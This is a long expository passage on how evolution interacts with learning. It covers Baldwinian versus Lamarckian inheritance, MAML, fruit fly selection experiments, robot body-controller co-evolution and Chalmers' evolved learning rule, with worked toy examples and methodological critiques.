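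The experiment can't show whether early mistakes caused the cells to evolve towards innate behaviour. The learning cells passed on some of their learned weights, so this wasn't Baldwinian evolution. The program also gave every newborn learner a random final layer, so its complete behaviour could never become innate. And cells learned partly from a shared store of experience, so a newborn could benefit from other cells' mistakes without suffering the consequences. Separating these influences would require a version in which the young can learn without risking death or losing chances to reproduce, and tests of newborn cells before they have learned anything.

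## Does evolution produce good behaviour or good learners?

In Hoke's experiment, the balance between instinct and learning depended on how the agents were scored. The balance also depends on whether offspring face the same task as their parents, since an inherited answer is useful only while the task stays the same.

### A target that changes sign

In a simple example, a coin toss sets a target to +1 or −1 at the start of each life. The agent outputs a single number, and its error is the squared distance between that number and the target. The genotype has two genes, the starting output θ and a learning rate α, which sets how far the agent moves its output when it learns.

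An agent that can't learn gives the same output in every life. If it always outputs 1, its error is 0 in half of its lives and 4 in the other half, or 2 on average. If it always outputs 0, its error is 1 every time. The average error for any fixed output θ is 1 + θ², so the lowest average error that innate behaviour can reach is 1, when θ is 0.

Now let the agent take one step of gradient descent after seeing the target y. The slope of its error is 2(θ − y), and the agent moves its output against that slope:

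θ′ = θ − 2α(θ − y)

Subtracting y from both sides gives θ′ − y = (1 − 2α)(θ − y), so the step multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − 2α. The average squared error after learning is therefore (1 − 2α)² × (1 + θ²). For an agent that starts at 0, the errors are:

| Learning rate α | Average error at birth | Average error after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
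| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Above 0.5 the agent overshoots, and at 1 it ends up as far beyond the target as it began short of it.

The error at birth is the same in every row, so selection on the score at birth can't favour any learning rate over another, and mutations in that gene build up by chance. Selection on the score after learning pushes the rate towards 0.5. Once the rate gets there, the error after learning is zero whatever the starting output, so the starting output can drift (the hiding effect again). Averaging the two columns, as a score over the lifetime would, keeps both genes under selection.

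Suppose instead that the target is +1 in every life. The error after learning is then (1 − 2α)² × (θ − 1)², which is zero if the agent is born with an output of 1 or has a learning rate of 0.5. The purely innate solution, which a changing target rules out, now gets the same score after learning as the learned one, so which one spreads depends on which mutations turn up first. Counting the mistakes made before learning would favour the innate solution and lead to genetic assimilation.

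### Evolution compared with MAML

In the curve-fitting task of Fernando and colleagues, the target is a whole wave instead of a number. They drew a new set of waves in each generation, with heights between 0.1 and 5 and starting points spread over half a cycle. Without learning, the best answer is the average of these waves, which has a height of 1.6. Its mean squared error would be about 2.9 if the test points covered whole cycles evenly, a modest improvement on the 4.3 from always answering 0.

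Fernando and colleagues evolved the starting weights in two ways. One was an ordinary genetic algorithm with 100 networks. The other, called natural evolution strategies, keeps a bell-shaped distribution over possible weights, samples 25 networks from it, and shifts the distribution towards the ones that score well. They compared both with MAML (short for model-agnostic meta-learning), a method that Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published in 2017. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and MAML does it with calculus instead of evolution:

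1. Start with one set of weights, θ.
2. For each of several tasks, make a copy and train it for one or a few gradient steps on a handful of examples.
3. Measure the error of each trained copy on other examples from the same task.
4. Work out how a small change in θ would have changed those errors, move θ in the direction that reduces their average, and repeat.

With one training step, the quantity that MAML tries to minimise is the average over tasks of

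L(θ − α∇L(θ))

where L is the error on a task and ∇L is its slope. This is an error after learning, so MAML and Baldwinian evolution pursue the same goal. The trained copies are thrown away each time, just as Baldwinian offspring start without what their parents learned.

MAML and evolution differ in how they improve θ. In the two-target example with a learning rate of 0.25, the error after one step is 0.25 × (1 + θ²). The slope of this expression is 0.5θ, so MAML moves θ steadily towards 0. Evolution also moves θ towards 0, but by mutating it and keeping the values that score better. With the learning rate held at 0.25, no value of θ can bring the error below 0.25. Evolution can reduce the error to zero by mutating the learning rate as well, whereas in the version of MAML that Fernando and colleagues describe, the experimenter sets the rate.

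MAML's fourth step can take a lot of computation because it has to trace how a change in θ would have altered every training step. This requires second derivatives and becomes impractical when there are many steps. Evolution needs only the final score, so it can handle long periods of learning and evolve things that have no slope, such as a list of on-off settings.

In the curve-fitting task, both evolutionary methods reached errors similar to MAML's. Every network in a generation trained on the same 25 waves, so the genetic algorithm, with 100 networks, needed 2,500 short training runs per generation, while one MAML update on 25 waves needs 25. Each MAML run takes more computation because of the second derivatives, but probably far less than 100 times as much. Fernando and colleagues themselves say that MAML is more data-efficient in simple cases, so the argument for evolution here is that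 it works when MAML can't be applied.

They also compared each network's speed of adaptation to a new wave with that of a network pretrained in the usual way to predict waves. Ordinary pretraining reduces error before any adaptation, so it is close to optimising the score at birth. The evolved networks and the MAML network all adapted faster than the pretrained network, as the two-target example would suggest. However, Fernando and colleagues took the results for MAML and the pretrained network from the 2017 paper instead of running them again.

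One evolved network, tested before it had learned anything, already produced a wave. Five learning steps then changed its output to fit the wave it had been given. The innate behaviour that evolved here was therefore only what all the tasks had in common, and the network still had to learn the height and position of each wave.

### Cheetahs that had to change direction or speed

Fernando and colleagues compared Baldwinian, Lamarckian and Darwinian evolution in the two cheetah tasks. The cheetah was a flat simulated animal whose network chose among 12 actions, each a set of seven forces for its motors. Agents inherited these forces, which could evolve along with the network's starting weights and the learning algorithm's settings. Each population had 500 agents. Each of the ten episodes lasted 30 simulated seconds, long enough for 75 weight updates, and rewards earned while learning counted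 towards an agent's score.

In the direction task, the cheetah had to run forwards in one episode and backwards in the next. In the speed task, it had to match a target speed that rose by 0.2 with each episode. Baldwinian agents returned to their inherited weights before every episode. Lamarckian agents carried their weights from one episode into the next and passed on the weights they had after the tenth. Darwinian agents did not learn.

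| Task | How the goal changed between episodes | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | switched to the opposite direction | Baldwinian | Darwinian | Lamarckian |
| Speed | rose by a small step | Lamarckian | Baldwinian | Darwinian |

The Baldwinian cheetahs learned to run whichever way the episode required, while the Lamarckian ones only ever ran backwards. In the direction task, evolution raised the Baldwinian learning rates to between 0.005 and 0.01 and lowered the Lamarckian rates to about 0.00001, which is practically no learning. Baldwinian agents also evolved to give more weight to immediate rewards, and Lamarckian agents to distant ones.

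The two-target example suggests why the learning rates diverged. Let the target alternate between +1 and −1, and let fitness depend on the average of the errors before and after each learning step, since the cheetahs' early mistakes counted too. One kind of agent returns to an output of 0 before each episode. The other starts each episode with the output it had at the end of the last one. After a few episodes their average errors settle at these values:

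| Learning rate α | Returns to 0 each time | Carries its output over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

An agent that carries its output over and learns perfectly starts each episode with the output that suited the previous one. That output is at a distance of 2 from the new target, for an error of 4, which the agent then corrects to 0. In the last column, the agent would do better not to learn, so selection favours a learning rate of zero there and a high rate in the middle column.

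The result depends on how much of each episode the agent spends recovering. With one test before the learning step and nine after it, the perfect learner that carries its output over would have an average error of 0.4, and learning would be worthwhile again. If this explanation is right for the cheetahs, they must have spent a large part of each episode turning round, or never managed to turn round at all.

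The same reasoning explains the result on the speed task. An agent that had just matched one target was only 0.2 away from the next, whereas an agent that always started from the middle of the range would have been 0.5 away on average. So Lamarckian agents started closer to each new target, but only because the speeds came in ascending order. If Fernando and colleagues had shuffled the ten speeds, the previous target would have been about 0.73 from the next on average, and starting in the middle would have been better. They conclude that Baldwinian evolution is better when tasks are varied or change quickly, and that Lamarckian evolution is better when tasks are similar, but the speed result doesn't separate the effect of the tasks' similarity from the effect of their order.

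These comparisons rest on very little data. The direction task had five runs, two Baldwinian, two Lamarckian and one Darwinian. The two Baldwinian runs had different setups. One also evolved a setting for every weight that switched learning on or off, modelled on Hinton and Nowlan's question marks, and it did slightly worse than the other. The Lamarckian cheetahs finished behind the Darwinian one despite having evolved to learn almost nothing, which would have made them nearly Darwinian. Bad luck in getting stuck running backwards may explain this as well as any effect of inheritance does.

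The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of inheritance, because the Lamarckian agents differed from the Baldwinian ones both in what they passed on and in whether they kept their weights between episodes. A third group, which kept its weights between episodes but passed on only the original ones, would show which difference mattered. The finding that high learning rates evolved under Baldwinian evolution is better supported, because it agrees with a clear theoretical argument. An agent that can't know in advance which way it will have to run must learn the direction during its lifetime.

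### A fixed task that didn't become instinct

In the two-target example, evolution on a fixed task could produce either good behaviour at birth or good learners. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, gave networks the same task in every generation and got good learners that performed no better at birth than untrained networks.

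Midler and Pan Vazquez's method, which they call evolutionary conditioning, is Baldwinian evolution. Fitness is a network's performance after a short period of gradient descent, and offspring inherit the untrained weights with a little random noise added. Using the same network designs, they compared this with two simpler methods, evolution alone, with fitness measured on untrained behaviour, and gradient descent alone.

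The first task was to balance a pole on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. Networks produced by either of the simpler methods lasted all 1,000 steps every time. After 2,000 generations of evolutionary conditioning, a network tested at birth kept the pole up for an average of 5.3 steps, compared with 6.9 for an untrained network. Midler and Pan Vazquez found that its choices of left or right still agreed with those of the successful networks more often than expected by chance, and they take this as a sign of hidden learning. That interpretation seems generous, given that the network drops the pole almost immediately. The obvious test would be to train the network and see whether it learned to balance faster than an untrained one, but they report such a test only for the second task.

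In that task, a network learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly and has wings. Each generation had 100 networks, which trained for 100 passes through the data before Midler and Pan Vazquez scored them. Over 4,000 generations, the error of the networks at birth stayed flat or got worse. But the number of passes they needed to learn the facts fell steadily:

| Network | Training passes needed |
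|---|---|
| No evolution | 1,597 |
| After 4,000 generations of evolutionary conditioning | 148 |

Over 4,000 generations, the networks became more than ten times faster at learning something they still didn't know at birth. Testing them only at birth would have shown no improvement.

Evolution alone solved the same task with the same kind of network, so the facts could have become innate, but they didn't. Evolutionary conditioning did not penalise errors made before training, so a network born with the facts had no advantage over one that could learn them in 100 passes. The networks still needed 148 passes at the end, so their scores could still improve, and faster learning was apparently easier to find than innate knowledge.

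Random mutation may explain part of the speed-up, even if selection did nothing useful, because it could have made the weights larger and the networks quicker to train. The networks began with weights between −0.1 and 0.1. Gradient descent is often slow when weights are this small, because the size of the adjustment to one layer depends on the weights in the next. Each generation then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If nothing constrained the weights, 4,000 generations of this would have spread them out to a standard deviation of about 0.01 × √4,000, or 0.63, roughly ten times the original spread.

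This could also explain why the conditioned networks learned all the levels of distinction at about the same time, while networks trained in the usual way learned broad ones first, such as plants from animals, and finer ones like birds from fish later. Learning all the levels together can also happen when a network starts with large random weights. Midler and Pan Vazquez don't report a control in which they picked parents at random for 4,000 generations, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from selection on the score after learning. They also give a standard deviation of zero for the 148 passes, which suggests that they retrained one evolved network several times. If so, their tiny p-value shows that this network learned quickly, but gives little indication of whether another evolutionary run would produce one like it.

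### Fruit flies in a changing world

The experiments with real flies don't have this particular problem, because breeders can keep control lines under the same conditions without selecting them. In the fruit fly experiment described above, Mery and Kawecki favoured the same fruit in every generation, and innate preferences changed. In an earlier experiment, they switched the favoured fruit every generation. Kawecki (2010) describes the results in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*.

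The procedure was otherwise similar. The flies spent three hours with two jellies, one of which contained quinine, and then received fresh jelly without quinine. Mery and Kawecki bred the next generation only from eggs laid during this second period on the fruit that had not been bitter, so they were again scoring the flies after learning.

A fixed preference is no help when the favoured fruit keeps alternating. Compare three kinds of fly by multiplying the shares of eggs they lay on the favoured fruit over two generations:

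| Kind of fly | Orange favoured | Pineapple favoured | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Innate preference for orange | 70% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Learns, but not very well | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

The shares multiply because the second generation descends from the survivors of the first. A line of flies with an innate preference for orange loses more in the pineapple generation than it gained in the one before, so it does worse than a line with no preference. Even a line of mediocre learners does much better than either.

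To measure learning separately from innate preference, Mery and Kawecki trained some flies to avoid pineapple and others to avoid orange, then compared the share of eggs each group laid on orange. The learning score was the difference between the two shares, so if the first group laid 70% of its eggs on orange and the second 40%, the score would be 0.3. A population that had a strong innate preference for orange but learned nothing might lay 90% on orange in both groups, and would score 0.

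At the start of the experiment, the flies showed no detectable learning on this measure. Within about two dozen generations, all the selected populations had evolved a clear response, while the unselected controls still had none. The controls learned more slowly, but with enough training they reached scores similar to those of the selected flies. They also forgot sooner, losing most of what they had learned within an hour, while the selected flies still showed an effect after three hours. Selection had improved an ability the flies already had, and the improvement carried over to a different kind of learning task.

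Kawecki reports that the flies selected for better learning competed less well as larvae and had shorter lives, neither of which affected the score that Mery and Kawecki used. These disadvantages may be why wild flies haven't evolved to learn as well as they could. Selection for learning also doesn't always succeed. Kolss and Kawecki tried to breed flies that were better at avoiding a smell they had experienced along with violent shaking, but the flies didn't improve.

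### When experience is a poor guide

Alternating the favoured fruit made instinct useless, but the flies' own experience in each generation was a perfect guide to where they should lay. Experience may be less reliable in nature. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, point out a paradox in the common view that animals learn because their environments change. Change between generations favours learning because it makes inherited behaviour out of date. But if the environment changes so quickly that animals can't use today's experience to predict tomorrow's conditions, learning doesn't help them.

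We can separate these effects with two probabilities. Suppose orange is the better fruit with probability p, and a fly's early experience points to the better fruit with probability q, whichever fruit it is. A fly that always chooses orange is right with probability p, while one that follows its experience is right with probability q. When p is at least one half, the fly that learns is right more often if q is greater than p.

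| How often orange is best (p) | How often experience is right (q) | Always choose orange | Follow experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the third row, the world changes constantly, but learning is still worthless. In the fourth row, experience is very reliable but no better than a fixed habit, so evolution would favour the habit if learning had any disadvantage. Knowing how fast the environment changes isn't enough to predict what will evolve.

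In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) studied this question in fruit flies. According to Aimee Dunlap's dissertation of the same year, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), she bred flies for 30 generations while varying how reliable their experience was and how fixed the best action was. Whether a population evolved to learn or not to learn depended on the combination of the two, as her model had predicted.

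Experiments like this are valuable because the breeder controls the population's evolutionary history. The alternative is to compare existing species, but Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) note in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that such comparisons depend on assumptions about an evolutionary past that is often unknowable.

Dunlap's second experiment tested what the flies would become good at learning. Many animals learn some associations more easily than others, which biologists call prepared learning. UMSL (2014), a news page from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, gives the example of monkeys that learn to fear snakes but not flowers. An evolutionary explanation for this difference is easy to invent but much harder to test.

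The flies encountered egg-laying sites that differed in smell and colour. Dunlap varied the reliability of each cue separately, so that smell was a good guide and colour a poor one in some populations, and the reverse in others. After 40 generations, flies learned better about the cue that had been reliable in their population than about the other cue. Dunlap and Stephens published the experiment in 2014 as *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*.

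The same cue had been the reliable one for 40 generations, and these flies evolved a bias towards it, much as the curve-fitting networks started with a wave. Neither "good behaviour" nor "good learners" quite describes them. A fly bred where smell was reliable would be well prepared for another world where smell was reliable, but it would be slower to learn if colour became the better guide.

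## How does the choice change the robots that evolve?

In most of the experiments so far, evolution changed what agents knew or how they learned, but not their bodies. When evolution also designs a robot's body, a newborn robot usually inherits its controller, the program or network that moves its parts, from a parent with a slightly different body. A score at birth then measures how well the old controller suits the new body, so a good body can score poorly.

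*Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (Cheney, Bongard and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a four-legged robot whose controller swings each leg with just enough force for a step. A mutation gives the robot's offspring longer legs, which could take longer strides, but the inherited controller swings them too weakly. Suppose the parent walks 50 metres and the offspring walks 30, but the offspring would walk 70 after learning retuned its controller. Selection would reject the longer legs if it scored the offspring at birth, but keep them if it scored the offspring after learning.

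### Protecting new bodies

Cheney and colleagues gave each new body several generations in which its controller could evolve to suit it, rather than letting individual robots learn. Their simulated robots consisted of up to 125 soft cubes, called voxels, some of which expanded and contracted like muscles. Each mutation changed either the body or the controller. The program tracked how many generations had passed since a robot's body last changed, and a robot could be replaced only by a better one whose controller had had no more time to adapt to its body.

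The table gives averages from 30 runs of 5,000 generations. An "overtake" happens when a new body starts out worse than its parent and later beats it.

| What the program protected | Distance travelled (voxels) | Overtakes by new bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7 | 1.4 |
| New bodies | 32.0 | 76.7 |
| New controllers | 22.0 | 1.3 |

Protecting newcomers also keeps a population varied, which might help by itself. But protecting new controllers should preserve variety too, and it brought no significant gain (last row). The benefit therefore seems to come from giving controllers time to adapt to new bodies.

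A later test was less favourable. In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, Mertan and Cheney (2025) mapped a small problem completely by training a controller for each of the 1,305,840 usable bodies that fit in a three-by-three grid of voxels. They then ran three evolutionary methods 100 times each and counted the runs that ended near the best possible performance. Protecting new bodies succeeded in 13 runs, protecting young lineages in 17, and keeping the best robot for each combination of active and passive voxels in 22.

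This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because both rival methods also shelter weak newcomers, whereas Cheney and colleagues compared protection with no shelter. Mertan and Cheney suggest a different explanation, which is that they protected a robot after any change to its body, while the original method required a minimum change. But Cheney and colleagues used that minimum only for larger robots, and the results in the table above didn't depend on it.

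The complete map also let Mertan and Cheney measure how much scores understated the potential of new bodies. In all three methods, changing a robot's body lowered its score by more than it lowered what the body could achieve with a trained controller. Some runs got stuck one voxel away from a better body. When Mertan and Cheney used each body's trained score as its fitness instead, evolution consistently found near-optimal bodies with half the population and a tenth of the generations. Those figures exclude the computation used to train more than a million controllers beforehand, but the result shows that the bodies themselves weren't hard to search.

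The experiments in *The Dynamic of Body and Brain Co-Evolution* (2020) suggest that changes to the body don't necessarily destroy a robot's skills, and that evolving body and controller together helps mainly because each adapts to the other. Mertan and Cheney found some support for the second point. For two of the five best bodies, a controller trained from scratch in the finished body was unlikely to match one that had evolved while the body was changing. Even a score taken after long training may therefore undervalue a body. However, the evolved robots were the best from 300 runs, while training from scratch was tried only ten times per body, so luck may explain part of the gap.

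### Bodies that make learning easier

In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues evolved agents that inherited only their bodies, not their controllers. Each agent had a spherical head and up to ten cylindrical limbs. Mutations could add or remove limbs, change their length or density, or alter their joints, but the body always stayed symmetrical. Each agent started with a random controller and learned from reward for 5 million steps. Its fitness was its average reward over roughly the last 100,000 steps.

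Each run began with 576 different bodies. The program repeatedly picked four agents at random, made a mutated copy of the fittest, trained the copy, and removed the oldest agent from the population. A run trained about 4,000 bodies over roughly ten generations, in one of three environments: flat ground, rough ground, or rough ground where the agent also had to push a box to a target. According to the published version of *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, average fitness roughly tripled in the first two environments and doubled in the third.

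Later generations also reached a set level of fitness sooner. The researchers chose the level that only the best quarter of the first generation had reached, and measured how long the 100 best agents of each generation took to reach it. This time halved within ten generations. In one lineage on flat ground, an eighth-generation agent matched the final performance of its first-generation ancestor in a fifth of the time, and went on to perform twice as well.

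Gupta and colleagues call this a morphological Baldwin effect, meaning one that works through the body. They consider it a stronger form than earlier authors had proposed, because fitness depended only on final performance and did not directly reward fast learning. They argue that stable, energy-efficient bodies are easier to control, so agents with such bodies both learn faster and finish with higher scores. Every agent started with a random controller, so the learned behaviour never became innate, and the result is a Baldwin effect only in the broad sense.

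Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, dispute that explanation. They point out that the agents' performance was still rising when learning stopped, so the final score favoured bodies that learned quickly over bodies that would eventually have done better. To separate the two qualities, they fitted a curve to each robot's performance f after C rounds of training:

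f = A × tanh(α × C / 3,000)

Here A is the performance the body can eventually reach, and α is how quickly it approaches that level. The tanh function rises steeply from 0 and then levels off at 1.

Song and colleagues evolved soft robots, training them for 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 rounds before scoring them. α rose clearly over the generations with 200 rounds of training but stayed roughly level with 3,000, by which point most robots had stopped improving. They conclude that the morphological Baldwin effect is an artefact of ending training too early.

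Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because Gupta and colleagues measured the time to reach a set fitness, not α. Suppose two bodies have the same α, but one can eventually score 100 and the other 200. By the formula, the second reaches a score of 75 in about 40% of the time the first needs. The time to reach a set fitness can therefore halve just because final performance improves, even if training is long enough to remove any bias towards fast learners. The bias was also modest by another of Song and colleagues' measures. In a task where robots carried a box, bodies that evolved with 200 rounds of training needed 2,086 rounds on average to come close to their best performance, compared with 2,201 for bodies that evolved with 3,000. The largest such gap across their three tasks was about 14%.

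The finding that evolved bodies reach a given standard sooner seems sound. It is less clear that they learn faster in any other sense, and stopping early may account for some of the improvement.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the evolved bodies helped with new tasks. They took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new controllers for eight tasks, such as patrolling, escaping from a hilly area, climbing a slope and moving a ball. Bodies that had evolved to push boxes over rough ground beat those from flat ground on seven of the eight. The differences grew when the agents had 1 million learning steps instead of 5 million. This is good evidence that harder environments produce more adaptable bodies. But all the bodies evolved with scoring after learning, so the test can't show whether scoring at birth would have produced less adaptable ones.

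### Modular robots with and without learning

A group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam has made that comparison more directly, though on the task used for selection. Its simulated robots consist of a core, plain bricks and motorised hinges, with at most ten parts in most experiments. In one condition, the program scores each newborn robot with its inherited controller. In the other, the newborn first tries many variations of that controller and is scored with the best one. Offspring inherit the controller as it was before learning, so this is Baldwinian evolution.

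The effect on bodies depended on the experiment. *Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (Luo, Zeeuwe and Eiben, 2021) selected robots for speed in any direction, and most evolved a snake-like body with one long limb, whether or not they learned. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (Luo, Stuurman and colleagues, 2021) selected robots for moving towards targets in three directions. The best robots that evolved without learning were flat and consisted almost entirely of hinges, while those that evolved with learning had more bricks and limbs, were more symmetrical, and differed more from one another.

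The steering rule may explain some of this difference. The controller turned a robot by slowing the joints on one side, which should work best in a body with limbs on both sides. A symmetrical body gains little from this rule if its inherited controller moves the limbs badly, but learning can fix the movement before the robot is scored. The two experiments also encoded bodies differently, so the task may not be the only reason their results differ.

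In both experiments, the average learning delta grew over the 30 generations. Luo and colleagues use the delta to measure how well a body supports learning, which they call morphological intelligence. But a larger delta can have other causes. A robot that moves twice as fast as another both before and after learning has twice the delta, even though both improve by the same proportion. The delta also grows if later robots perform worse at birth but reach the same level after learning. An inherited controller that is easier to improve can also raise the delta without any change in the body.

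### Passing on the learned controller

The same group then tested Lamarckian inheritance in *Lamarck's Revenge* (Luo, Miras and colleagues, 2023), evolving robots that had to reach two targets in order within 40 seconds. All newborns went through 280 learning trials before scoring. They passed on their inherited controllers in one condition and what they had learned in the other. The paper calls the first condition "Darwinian", but this report calls it Baldwinian.

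Copying a learned controller from one body to another requires a way to match the joints of the two bodies. Luo and colleagues gave every possible joint position its own set of connection weights in the genotype. After a robot learned, the program wrote its new weights into the sets for the positions where the robot had joints. Offspring with a joint in the same position could use those weights, and the sets for unused positions remained available to later generations.

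By the end of the 20 runs, average fitness was about 25% higher with Lamarckian inheritance than with Baldwinian. The Lamarckian population took about 14 generations to reach the fitness that the Baldwinian population reached in 30. Its newborns were better before they learned, and its learning delta was about 30% larger. The bodies hardly differed. Lamarckian robots were slightly more symmetrical and had somewhat more limbs and branches, but five of the eight measured traits showed no significant difference. Most of the advantage seems to have come from controllers that suited their bodies better at birth.

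Lamarckian populations also lost variety faster. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that these populations settled on better bodies sooner. It could equally mean that selection kept bodies similar to their parents' because inherited controllers worked best in similar bodies. In both conditions, offspring that resembled their parents more closely tended to have higher fitness, and this link was stronger with Lamarckian inheritance.

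A fixed goal favours Lamarckian inheritance, as it did when Fernando and colleagues' cheetahs had to match speeds that rose in small steps. Eiben (2024) reports in *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* that Lamarckian robots also did better when their surroundings changed. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) confirmed this on rugged ground that changed by varying amounts. But when the required direction of travel changed every generation and the two directions called for conflicting behaviour, passing on the controller as it was before learning worked better. A simple sensor that detected the change largely restored the Lamarckian advantage, probably because the controller could then produce different movements for the two directions, so what the parent learned was no longer wrong for its offspring.

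### Better bodies or better controllers?

In all the modular-robot experiments, bodies and inherited controllers evolved together, so either could have caused the growth in the learning delta. Luo and colleagues tried to separate their effects with two kinds of control experiment.

In *Lamarck's Revenge*, Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with fixed bodies. Each robot kept one of the random bodies from the first generation, while its controller evolved and learned as before. The delta barely grew, though it should have if better controllers were enough to explain the growth. With evolving bodies, the delta was about 14 times as large under Baldwinian inheritance and 20 times as large under Lamarckian. The researchers concluded that the growth came specifically from the bodies.

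The fixed-body result shows that most of the growth required bodies to evolve, but not that better bodies were its only cause. A random body may be unable to move well with any controller, so learning can improve little, however good its starting point. Bodies and controllers may also need to improve together.

Luo, Miras and colleagues used a different control in the version published two months later, *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* (2023). They gave every newborn a completely random body but kept its inherited controller, so only controllers could improve over the generations. The learning delta still grew, though more slowly than with evolving bodies. They now attribute the growth seen with evolving bodies partly to better bodies and partly to controllers that had become good starting points for learning in almost any body.

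The second interpretation is more convincing. A stronger test would put late controllers into early bodies and early controllers into late bodies, then give every combination the same training. The experiments of Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem because every newborn starts with a random controller, so evolution can improve only the body.

### Counting robots or counting trials

Learning before scoring requires many more tests. van Diggelen, Ferrante and Eiben (2022), in *Comparing lifetime learning methods for morphologically evolving robots*, give the example of a search that creates 10,000 robots. If each one tries 1,000 controllers, the search needs 10 million tests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a test costs compared with a new robot. If a search builds R robots and gives each n tests, its total cost is

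R × (cost of building a robot + n × cost of a test)

Building a physical robot can take much longer than testing it. Luo, Stuurman and colleagues suppose that a robot takes 12 hours to make and a new controller takes 70 seconds to try. Making and testing 1,000 robots one after another would then take about 501 days, but testing 1,000 controllers on an existing robot would take less than a day.

The snake-robot experiment shows how much the answer depends on the details. With learning, the population's average speed after 20 generations matched that of evolution alone after 30, so it took 550 robots instead of 800. By generation 30, the difference in speed wasn't statistically significant. Luo and colleagues assume that building a robot takes about four hours and a test takes 30 seconds. They count 55,000 tests for the learning robots, or 100 each, but in describing their method they give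 250 each. The table gives the total for both figures.

| Method | Robots | Tests | Building time | Testing time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution alone | 800 | 800 | 3,200 hours | 7 hours | 3,207 hours |
| Learning, 100 tests each | 550 | 55,000 | 2,200 hours | 458 hours | 2,658 hours |
| Learning, 250 tests each | 550 | 137,500 | 2,200 hours | 1,146 hours | 3,346 hours |

Learning takes about a sixth less time than evolution alone with 100 tests per robot, but slightly longer with 250. In a simulator, where making a new body takes almost no time, learning is far slower in both cases because it uses at least 69 times as many tests to reach the same average speed.

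Luo, Stuurman and colleagues also compared the two methods on the target task with equal numbers of tests. After 150,000 tests, evolution alone had created 50,000 robots and evolution with learning only 500. The average robot was slightly better without learning, but the best robot was much better with it, so an engineer who needs one good robot would choose learning even when both methods get the same number of tests. This doesn't show that learning improved *evolution*, however. In one pair of runs that stopped at 30,000 tests, the best robot scored 31.9 with learning and 1.9 without. The robot that scored 31.9 was one of the 100 initial random bodies, so its score came entirely from the search for a controller.

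In the published version of *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*, Luo and colleagues defend comparing the methods by generation, even though one method uses far more tests, because making a new robot takes much more effort than making a new controller. This is reasonable if every candidate will be a physical machine. If the search takes place in a simulator and only the winner gets built, a fair comparison gives each method the same total simulation time. In both cases, the final robots from each method should get the same additional training before they are compared. Otherwise, a robot from evolution alone may lose only because nobody tuned its controller.

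Song and colleagues tried to reduce the total amount of training by adjusting it as evolution went on. Their program starts each generation with 500 rounds of training and provisionally selects the survivors. If the survivors' average α is more than 10% above the whole population's, the program trains every robot for another 100 rounds and selects again, up to a limit of 2,000 rounds. Across the three tasks, robots received between 584 and 1,064 rounds on average, which is 65% to 81% less training than in runs with 3,000 rounds for everyone, and the best robots performed about as well. However, they chose the 10% threshold by trying six values on the same three tasks, and these figures don't include the training used in those trials. On a new task, an engineer might have to repeat the trials or accept a threshold that works less well.

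## When does evolved learning work only on the tasks used for selection?

Evolution can fit a learning process to the tasks used to score it, just as Song and colleagues may have fitted their training threshold to three particular tasks. Agents then improve a lot during their lives on the *selection tasks*, which determine their fitness, but hardly at all on *held-out tasks*, which the experimenter has kept out of selection.

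An agent that scores well after learning may have a genotype that describes a process for working out the answer from experience. Or the genotype may already contain the answer, along with a process that expresses it over the agent's life, as a tadpole grows legs without being taught. Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, showed that the number of tasks used for selection can determine which of these evolves.

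### A learning rule in 35 bits

Chalmers used about the simplest neural networks that can learn. Each had two to seven inputs, plus one that was always on, all connected directly to a single output between 0 and 1. A task was a list of on-off input patterns with the right answer, 0 or 1, for each. One task was to detect whether the fifth input was on, and another was to pick out one particular pattern from 12.

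The genotype contained no connection weights. Instead, it contained a formula for changing them:

Δw = k<sub>0</sub>(k<sub>1</sub>w + k<sub>2</sub>a + k<sub>3</sub>o + k<sub>4</sub>t + k<sub>5</sub>wa + k<sub>6</sub>wo + k<sub>7</sub>wt + k<sub>8</sub>ao + k<sub>9</sub>at + k<sub>10</sub>ot)

Here w is the current weight of a connection, a is the activity of its input, o is the network's output and t is the right answer. The network applied the same formula to every connection after every example. The genotype had 35 bits. Five set the overall scale, k<sub>0</sub>, and three set each of the other ten coefficients to 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4.

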